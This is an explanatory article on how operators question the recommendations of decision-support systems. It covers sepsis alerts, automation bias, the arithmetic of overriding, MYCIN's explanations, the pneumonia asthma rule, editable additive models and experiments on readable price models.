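# How people check and challenge the recommendations of data-driven systems

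## What it takes to question a recommendation

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, a prediction or a proposed decision but leaves the final decision to them. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients whose condition may be worsening, courts use them to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and welfare offices use them to select cases for closer review. Any output meant to guide the decision counts as a recommendation, even a bare risk score. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation at work and decides whether to act on it. Usually the operator has no reason to dispute it, but when a recommendation looks odd, they have to work out, often quickly, whether the software or their own impression is wrong.

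Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, challenged an alert in his hospital's emergency department. An elderly woman had just arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol required quick treatment, so the charge nurse told Hart to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. He warned that her kidneys were not working well enough and that the usual volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid volume.

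This account comes from Hart, and the hospital would not comment on the case, so we don't know what the fluids would have done. Nothing in the account shows that the woman did not have sepsis. The alert may have been a good prediction, but the treatment that the protocol attached to it did not suit her.

Hart's refusal was an override, meaning a decision that departs from the recommendation. It came after a look at the patient, which was a small case-level audit, meaning a check on whether one particular recommendation is sound. This differs from testing a whole system. Many American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from the software company Epic, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than its marketing claimed (Epic says that clinical studies found better outcomes, and that a second version performs better). A hospital can learn from such an evaluation how often to expect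 bad alerts, but a nurse cannot use it to tell whether the alert now on the screen is one of them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction between "real-time" oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the report on one patient, and "systemic" oversight, such as a designer watching for a drop in accuracy over many cases.

### Information, skill, time and authority

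Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for effective oversight. The relevant cues have to be available, the person has to notice them and interpret them correctly, the person has to be able to act, and the action has to be feasible in the situation. An operator considering a single recommendation therefore needs information from a source other than the recommendation, the skill to judge that information, time, and the authority to depart from the advice.

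Hart knew about the catheter, and software that works from electronic records often lacks facts of this kind. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, gave Scientific American the examples of how patients answer questions and how they walk. Similarly, call screeners at a child-welfare hotline hear the caller as well as see a risk score. But the information has to be separate from what the software used, and operators can easily misjudge whether it is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a physician who has a test result, receives a recommendation that already takes the result into account, and treats the two as independent evidence. The physician then counts the result twice, and agreement between operator and software means little when both judgments are based on the same number.

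People need enough expertise to interpret the information in front of them. A visitor to the emergency department could have seen the catheter too, without knowing what it implied about fluids. Knowing something about how the software fails also helps, but familiarity alone may only make people warier of all its recommendations. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Those who knew such systems better followed the recommendations less often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), discussing software that analyses bone marrow samples, points out that hospitals want it because specialists are scarce, and that the people who nominally check it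 may become less able to do so over time. This is a plausible concern about the future, not a measured decline.

How much time people have to question a recommendation depends partly on how many alerts they receive. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Bedside staff must evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Barot reports that very short deliberation leads to decisions close to the software's suggestion, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, finds conflicting results and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. The effort of correcting a recommendation may matter as much as the time available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised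 experiment with 2,784 participants on an annotation task, in which people corrected fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work.

Authority is the need that designers can most easily overlook, because it depends on workplace rules rather than on the screen. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukemia and was sure the algorithm hadn't accounted for the leukemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, hospital rules required her to get a physician's approval before overriding the alert, and she could have been disciplined if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, though this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. Hart did refuse, but a physician had to settle the matter in his case too.

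If any one of the four is in short supply, the check fails, and a log of decisions would not show which one was short. Beebe's blood draw would appear in the log as a recommendation that the operator accepted.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Even an operator who has all four can show automation bias, which means following a system despite available information that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error, and describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students did a simulated flying task on a computer, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid was fallible and the gauges and map were always right.

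The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, so their catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that the operator overrides) was about 35%. They did so even though they guessed that only about 82% of the aid's directives were right, when the true figure was 94%. So doubting a system in general does not make people check its individual recommendations. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it.

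People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results, often after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast how well business students would do or how many airline passengers each American state would have. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Across the five studies, 741 people first saw both sets of forecasts next to the true results, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Those 741 people were still among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered confidence in it in every study that tested this, but seeing a human make larger mistakes mostly did not lower confidence in the human.

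Those participants were choosing a forecaster in advance, not picking out bad forecasts one at a time, so the result is more relevant to whether people will use a system at all than to how well they check a single case. Aversion also depends on the situation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found a modest preference for AI (0.27 standard deviations) when people thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and a larger preference for humans otherwise (0.50). A clerk with a thousand similar forms would probably prefer AI, while a nurse with an unusual patient would probably prefer a human.

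### The arithmetic of overriding

Both faults cost accuracy, and for a choice between two options it is possible to say exactly how much. Let p be the probability that the system is right, c the catch rate, and f the false override rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that the operator overrides. The final decision is right in two situations. Either the system was right and the operator left it alone, which happens with probability p(1 − f), or the system was wrong and the operator overrode it, which happens with probability (1 − p)c. With only two options, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. The joint accuracy is therefore

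p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c.

Without the operator it would be p. The operator adds (1 − p)c and takes away pf, so overriding helps only if (1 − p)c is larger than pf, or in other words if

c/f > p/(1 − p).

A system that is right 90% of the time gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and 100 wrong. An operator who catches half the errors corrects 50 cases. But if the operator also overrides 10% of the correct recommendations, 90 cases that were right become wrong, and accuracy falls to 86%, which is worse than the system alone. If the operator overrides only 5% of the correct recommendations, 45 of those cases become wrong and accuracy is 90.5%, slightly better than the system alone.

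The required ratio climbs steeply as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil:

| System's accuracy (p) | c/f must exceed | If c = 50%, f must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

People often reject too many correct outputs, relative to the wrong ones they catch, to improve on the system's accuracy. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of a panel of language models that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. At that ratio of 4.4, overriding every output they disagreed with would improve two-way decisions only if the system's accuracy were below about 81%. People did worse in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025),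 where those with advice from a 90% accurate lie-detection model reached 76% accuracy. This implies that they rejected more than 15% of the correct verdicts, and more than 20% if they also caught half the errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people override recommendations so often because the person who answers for a decision wants to contribute to it, and because people treat accurate systems as less accurate than they are. Skitka's students made this last mistake too.

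Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that if the software is more accurate than the human, and the final decision never departs from an answer on which the two agree, the pair does better than either alone exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones. In the seven clinical studies they examined, the pair came out ahead in three. In the other four, the software was more accurate than the clinicians, whose right overrides did not outnumber their wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong system erodes people's correction of it. Given the table above, we would expect such failures even if clinicians stayed just as alert, so the seven studies are weak evidence of erosion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers some support for it, quoting an earlier review that found more automation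 bias with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If so, c falls as the required ratio rises.

In one American city, an algorithm recommended whether bail judges should release or detain defendants before trial. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compared each judge with the algorithm at the same rate of release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these better judges put more weight on things that the algorithm did not consider, such as substance abuse and ability to pay bail. The weaker judges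 put more weight on demographic factors, and they also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but the better ones seem to have differed in which parts of it they used.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed case of sepsis is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. Suppose that catching an error does ten times as much good as a false override does harm. At 90% accuracy, the required ratio then drops from 9 to 0.9, and the operator who brought accuracy down to 86% is doing more good than harm. With more than two options, the required ratio rises, because rejecting a wrong answer no longer guarantees the right one. Hart could rule out fluids, but somebody still had to think of dopamine. If only 60% of caught errors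 end in the right answer, accuracy in the example falls from 90.5% to 88.5%, and the operator would do better to accept the system's recommendations.

The value p is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for the case an operator is looking at. Fluids may be the right advice for 90% of patients with a sepsis flag but for only 30% of those whose kidneys are failing (the figures are invented). An operator who rejected the advice for everyone in that smaller group would be right more often than the system. Being a selective operator mostly means recognizing such exceptions, which psychologists call "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's trips to the cinema but doesn't account for his having just broken his leg.

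### Forms of explanation

Developers often try to help by adding an explanation, meaning anything shown with a recommendation to say why it was made. For a sepsis alert it might take any of these forms:

- A readable rule sets out the conditions for the alert, such as a temperature and a heart rate above stated limits. It comes from an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read how each input changes the output.
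- Input weights list the measurements that raised or lowered this patient's score, and by how much.
- A highlighted image region marks the part of a scan that contributed most to the result. This suits radiology better than sepsis: a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain may shade the suspect area.
- Similar past cases are earlier patients with comparable records, shown along with what happened to them.
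- A "what would have changed the result" explanation gives a small change in the inputs that would have led to a different output, for instance a lower heart rate and no alert. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.
- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences. A language model can produce one for almost any output, and it may read well without matching the calculation behind the score.

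Gaube and colleagues list the limited effectiveness of explanations as one obstacle to oversight. One limit follows from the first of the operator's four needs. An explanation usually draws on the same data as the recommendation, so it is not independent evidence that the recommendation is right. It can still show the operator what the recommendation is based on. Hart would not have learned about the catheter from a list of inputs with no measure of kidney function, but he could have pointed to the missing measure when the charge nurse cited the alert.

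## Two medical programs whose rules could be read

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Specialists supplied much of its medical knowledge as if-then rules, which a doctor could call up during a consultation. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives one such rule as an example. If an organism is round and Gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a standard laboratory stain, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is Neisseria. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, which represents how strongly the specialists believed the conclusion when the conditions definitely held.

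MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it checked the conditions of each rule that could identify it, which could mean applying further rules or asking the doctor a question. It recorded these steps in a tree of goals. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see which rule the answer would be used in, and type it again to see why MYCIN was using that rule. Typing HOW showed how MYCIN had established a fact.

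In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. The organism was already known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught it in hospital, it probably belonged to the enterobacteria, the family that includes E. coli. A second WHY brought up the rule that would use the family to identify the organism itself. The doctor then asked HOW the program had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, and it displayed the rule responsible, with a certainty of 0.8. When the doctor asked HOW it had established the Gram stain, it showed that the doctor had entered this at question 11.

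That last reply may be the most useful one for auditing a single case. It separates what the program inferred from what the operator typed in, so a doctor who suspects a laboratory mistake can see which conclusions depend on it. It would also help the physician in the previous section who counted one test result twice, because the result appears at the bottom of the program's chain of inferences. The rule on the screen was the one the program had applied, whereas a language model's written rationale may not reflect how it reached its answer.

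### Tracing a wrong answer to a missing rule

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a companion program that let a medical expert find the source of a wrong conclusion and change MYCIN's rules without programming. In Davis's demonstration, MYCIN named E. coli and Pseudomonas as the probable causes of a blood infection. The expert rejected Pseudomonas and said that Klebsiella and Proteus were missing.

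TEIRESIAS displayed the rule that MYCIN had used to conclude Pseudomonas, which applied only when the organism's family was unknown. The expert thought the rule was sound, but said that MYCIN should have worked out the family, which was the enterobacteria. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that might have established this and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert found nothing wrong with either, so a rule had to be missing, and he typed one in: if the infection was a primary infection of the blood and the culture came from a normally sterile site, the organism was probably one of the enterobacteria. He corrected an error in how TEIRESIAS interpreted his English. TEIRESIAS also reported that most similar rules included a condition about where the organism entered the body, and he agreed to add that it had come from the gut. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, the results no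 longer included Pseudomonas and now included the two missing organisms.

Real faults would be harder to find than this one, which Davis had created by deleting a rule. He also appears in the session's log as the expert who wrote the replacement. The rerun covered only one patient, but the new rule would apply to every later patient who met its conditions. Someone would have to test the system on many cases to learn whether the rule was right for those patients too.

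MYCIN's rules also left out the reasons for them. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls puzzling over a simple rule about tetracycline and children under seven. Doctors avoid this antibiotic in young children because it can discolour growing teeth, but someone who doesn't know that can read the rule and still not know when it would be safe to break it. His earlier paper, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, argues that such rules compress an underlying model of disease, and that only this knowledge can justify them.

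### The asthma rule

Specialists wrote MYCIN's rules, so there was usually someone to ask about a strange one. A model fitted to hospital records, however, can contain rules that nobody wrote. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an example from a large American project of the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home.

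The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through many layers of weights that a person cannot make sense of. The usual measure of accuracy is AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On one of the project's datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. On another dataset, the neural network led by about 0.02.

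The project was also trying out a method that learned if-then rules from the records. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors found this absurd, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern was in the records. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient with asthma needs to know the risk without intensive care, which the records didn't show. A hospital following the model's advice could have sent home patients who needed intensive care to survive.

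No ordinary accuracy test would have caught this. The pattern held in the test records as well as the training records, so a model without it would probably have scored slightly worse. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the same kind of model works well for health insurers as it is, and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment. Insurers want to predict deaths under the care that patients normally receive, and the asthma rule is right for that purpose.

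The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to deal with it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or training without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received prompt care and so looked safe. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number, so they used that model instead.

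This caution carried its own risk, since a less accurate model also sends some of the wrong people home. But the risk was smaller than the gap in AUC suggests, because reproducing patterns like the asthma rule raised a model's AUC. Later work also supported the team's suspicion. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, a newer readable model showed that patients with chest pain or heart disease also looked safer in the same data. The rules from the 1990s had not included these patterns, and Caruana believes the neural network had learned them. Reading one model is therefore a poor way to audit another, even when both come from the same records.

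### How the curves add up

The newer model was a generalized additive model, which has the form

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ).

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if they survive, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g turns this probability into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant b₀ is the baseline, xⱼ is one input, such as age, and fⱼ is a curve that gives the number of points to add for each value of that input. Every curve in logistic regression must be a straight line, while the curves in an additive model can bend or jump. A person can still read each curve on its own, because no other input changes its shape. Caruana and colleagues also allowed ten terms that each combine two inputs, such as age and cancer, and drew these as heat maps.

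*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes one widely used way to fit such curves, the explainable boosting machine. It fits a very small decision tree using one input, calculates the remaining errors, fits another small tree to those errors using the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times in small steps. The trees for each input add up to that input's curve. Amsterdam built a model of this type to screen welfare applications, a case discussed later.

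Because the points are log odds, adding f points multiplies a patient's odds of dying by e^f. The table uses term values from the pneumonia model. It also uses Caruana and colleagues' round baseline of 10%, or −2.197 in log odds, and assumes all the patient's other terms are zero.

| Patient | Points added | Odds multiplied by | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Under 50 | −0.27 | 0.76 | 7.8% |
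| Aged 86 | +0.35 | 1.42 | 13.6% |
| Fever above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | 2.72 | 23.2% |
| Aged 86 with this fever | +1.35 | 3.86 | 30.0% |

The curves also revealed oddities in the data. The one for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Somebody had entered every normal rate as zero. The age curve was flat up to 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of insurance might explain the jump at 67. The jump at 86 may have come from doctors treating older patients differently, or it may be an accident of fitting the model. The drop after 100 was based on very few patients.

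An operator can use the same arithmetic on a single case. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and sorted each patient's terms by how much they raised the risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top six terms were all drugs, mostly for cancer or for suppressing the immune system. Together they added 1.54 points, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7 (the paper's figure, a tripling, is too low). A doctor could check whether the patient had received these drugs and whether they indicated the same thing about this patient as they usually do. The model gives only associations, so the doctor has to explain why the drugs are associated with a return to hospital.

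### Editing a curve by hand

Once a clinician has found a bad curve, someone can redraw it with GAM Changer, a tool that Wang, Kale and colleagues built and describe in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, join its ends with a straight line, force it to keep rising or falling, or set its effect to zero. Other panels show how the edit changes accuracy and which kinds of patients it affects. A history panel records every edit with a note of the reason, and the user can undo any edit.

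The team used it on the pneumonia model, with a physician and several researchers discussing each change on a video call. They set the asthma effect to zero. They replaced the jump at 86 with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, because the low scores just before the jump could keep patients from getting care. They also raised the risk of patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger ones. This edit affected 28 of the patients loaded into the tool, turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. The tool's panel showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

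A physician on the team also edited a model of sepsis in children, trained on the records of 26,564 patients. The model's predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104 °F. The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked before treating these children for sepsis, which would make this another case of past treatment distorting a prediction. The physician flattened the dip, concerned that a child might die because the model had scored their risk too low. For very low blood pressure, where many readings are probably measurement errors, the physician chose a high risk score, reasoning that a false alarm was better than a missed case. That is reasonable for sepsis, but false alarms would mean more work for the nurses who have to respond to each alert.

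So an edit often expresses a choice about what the model should do, as well as a correction of fact. Seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model disagreed about one curve, which gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought a lender shouldn't punish people for having no debt. Another refused to change the curve without asking a finance expert. Even setting the score for asthma to zero is a guess, because it gives these patients an average risk. Without treatment they are probably in much more danger than that, and the records can't show how much.

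Correlated inputs cause a more technical problem. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that when inputs carry overlapping information, many different sets of curves can give the same or nearly the same predictions. In the extreme case, where two inputs are identical, we can add any function h to one curve and subtract it from the other:

f₁(x) + f₂(x) = [f₁(x) + h(x)] + [f₂(x) − h(x)].

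Every prediction stays the same, but a clinician looking at the curves would get a different story.

Suppose, using invented figures, that good care lowers an asthma patient's log odds by 0.4, and that 0.25 of this appears in the model's asthma curve and 0.15 in its wheezing curve. From a baseline of 10%, a wheezing patient with asthma gets a predicted risk of 6.9%. If an editor sets the asthma effect to zero, the prediction rises to 8.7%, which is still below the baseline, although the asthma curve now looks harmless. If the developers instead remove asthma from the inputs and retrain the model, the wheezing curve may absorb most of the missing effect. If wheezing then lowers the log odds by 0.35, the prediction is 7.3%. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves change in this way when a model is retrained with different inputs. Their model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung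 disease, and they suspected the same cause as with asthma.

GAM Changer helps a little, because it lists the inputs that differ most between the selected patients and everyone else. But someone still has to work out which of those inputs' curves contain part of the same error. After an edit, it would be sensible to check the total predicted risk of asthma patients as well as the asthma curve. Training several copies of a model also helps show which curves are stable. *InstaSHAP* (2025) did this with five additive models on hospital data. All five were between 90.6% and 91.5% accurate, but their curves varied, and the paper attributes much of the variation to correlated inputs. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several such solutions instead of one.

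### Accuracy and clinical use

The 1990s team had to choose between accuracy and readability, but that choice is now much less stark for data that fit in a table. On the pneumonia records, Caruana and colleagues' model with paired terms reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared methods on 40 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which are readable, had a mean AUC of 0.919, and two leading unreadable methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, both had 0.917. This small lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, the averages imply that the three methods were within about 0.001 of each other, which is effectively a tie. Two more compact readable models scored 0.006 to 0.014 lower on average over all 40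 datasets.

A hospital still can't pick a readable method from a ranking, because which one works best depends on the data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the clear leaders at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, such as patients who die and patients who survive. The measures of difficulty that the researchers tried did not predict which method would work best.

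The clinical evidence is thinner. *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics*, a 2026 study, used blood chemistry to predict sepsis. The explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.864, and the next best, a standard boosting method, had 0.779. But the data came from only 39 people at one centre, the confidence interval ran from 0.736 to 1, and the study describes the model as not ready for clinical use. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt their edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, which would have been a better test than accuracy on old records. None of these comparisons measured whether people using a readable model catch more of its mistakes, which is what matters for the operator.

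### Who was able to read the rules

The people who examined these models had unusually good conditions. Davis knew MYCIN's rules and had a program to guide him through them. The pneumonia team could spend as long as they liked on one curve and had the authority to change the model for all later patients. A doctor in an emergency department has only minutes, sees one patient's score, and can at most override it.

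Recognizing the errors also took medical knowledge. A programmer could read that asthma lowers risk and take it for a discovery, and only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma patients could explain it. The dip in the children's fever curve is even harder to recognize as an error. Larger models are also harder to check. An expert can look through the 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an afternoon, but the readmission model had 4,456. A later experiment with a model of apartment prices found that showing people the whole model can make its mistakes harder to notice.

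A good display could give the operator some of what the reviewers had, but much depends on its design. For the readmission patients, Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that raised the risk most. If a pneumonia model used the same display for an asthma patient with a wrongly low score, the display would omit the asthma term, because that term lowers the risk. The doctor would find it only near the bottom of the full list.

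## An experiment on spotting a price model's mistakes

Experiments can test whether a doctor who sees one patient's score would notice a bad term in a readable model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, which used flats instead of patients because most people know something about homes. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results. In all, 3,800 people estimated what flats on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, most of them with the help of a model's prediction.

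The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The simpler of its two versions used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The formula explained 82% of the variation in sale prices. But it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a small flat, and the researchers used this to test whether people would spot the model's mistakes. The table shows the formula's prices for four one-bedroom flats from the experiments. The researchers made up the last two flats, so these have no sale price.

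| Bathrooms | Square feet | Formula's price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 788 | $878,000 | $1,170,000 |
| 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | none |
| 3 | 350 | $1,140,000 | none |

With one bathroom, the 726-square-foot flat would come out at $816,000.

The other version of the model had six more inputs, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway, but kept the same weights for bathrooms and floor area. Participants saw either the two-input or the eight-input model, with its weights either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat. After rounding to the nearest $100,000, the two versions gave the same prediction for every flat except the one with two bathrooms, so nearly any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was displayed.

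### What the visible weights changed

The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A fifth of them had no model. The others practised on ten flats, seeing the true price each time, and then worked through twelve more without feedback. For each flat they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The flats with two and three bathrooms always came last because Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

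People who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing its predictions. The average error in these guesses differed by as much as $129,000 between groups. But on the ten ordinary flats, their own price estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the hidden eight-input model. Every group with a model estimated prices more accurately than the group without one, but less accurately than the model alone, so following the model more closely would have improved their estimates. Among the four groups with a model, the average error in the final estimates differed by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average price.

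On the three-bathroom flat, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its $1.5 million price than people who did not (p = 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 1,000). The researchers had expected the visible weights to help people notice the mistake instead. People who saw the two-input formula estimated $1.48 million on average. The published statistics imply that the gap between the visible and hidden groups was only about $37,000, or 2.5% of the model's price. People with hidden weights were not good at catching the mistake either, and all four groups with a model gave higher prices than people without one.

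The two-bathroom flat is weaker evidence. People who saw the weights gave estimates that were further from its true price, but not statistically significantly closer to the model's prediction. That is odd, because an estimate between the true price and the prediction gets further from the true price as it moves towards the prediction.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and all the prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were much the same. The model now priced the three-bathroom flat at $150,000, and people who could see the two-input formula estimated $146,000. The estimates of people who could see the weights and people who couldn't differed by a little under 5% of the model's price.

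### Anchoring and overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes. One was anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen, even if it deserves little weight. Participants gave their final estimate with two numbers on the screen, the model's prediction and their own earlier guess of what it would be. Those who could see the formula could work out that the model would predict roughly $1.5 million, so both of their numbers were far too high. Those with a hidden model tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed that it would take the strange layout into account, and this lower guess pulled their final estimate down.

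The other proposed cause was information overload. Weights and sums take up attention, so people may not notice that a small flat has three bathrooms.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they learned about the model. They then saw its predictions, along with their own first estimates, which they could revise. People with visible weights did no worse than the others on either of the odd flats. This fits both explanations, because people now had their own number on the screen and had already looked at each flat without weights to distract them.

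The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model, using the weight of advice:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure showed no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Nor did it matter whether the display called the source of the predictions a model or a "Human Expert".

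The researchers collected all the first estimates in advance because of a problem in a pilot, where people estimated one flat's price, saw the model's prediction for it, and moved on to the next. Those who could see the two-input formula soon gave first estimates close to the model's predictions, probably because they had learned the weights. The same could happen at work. Some interfaces make operators record their own answer before they see the advice (a form of cognitive forcing, which a later section covers), but operators who have used a readable model for months may just be reproducing its answer.

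The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-input model. Participants did not have to guess the model's predictions, which removed one possible anchor. Half of them saw a note in red above each of the two three-bathroom flats. The note said that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account.

Without the note, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated price on both flats (p < 0.001). They had made no guesses of their own to anchor on, so overload looks like the better explanation. With the note, people who saw the weights and people who didn't were almost identical on the larger flat (p = 0.996), and any difference on the smaller one was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.10). The note also made people correct the model more overall, by about a third of a standard deviation. This was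 roughly as much as seeing the weights reduced correction among people without the note.

Overload is still a conjecture, because the researchers did not record where people looked or what they were thinking. A visible sum might also make a price look justified, and a warning could work by weakening that impression rather than by redirecting attention.

### How far the results carry

The participants were members of the public who were paid between $1.00 and $2.50 regardless of their accuracy. An estate agent would probably have noticed three bathrooms in 350 square feet without any help. The experiments used one task and one kind of model, and each included only two odd flats, all odd in the same way. I therefore expect the direction of the result, but not its size, to carry over to hurried people using unfamiliar displays.

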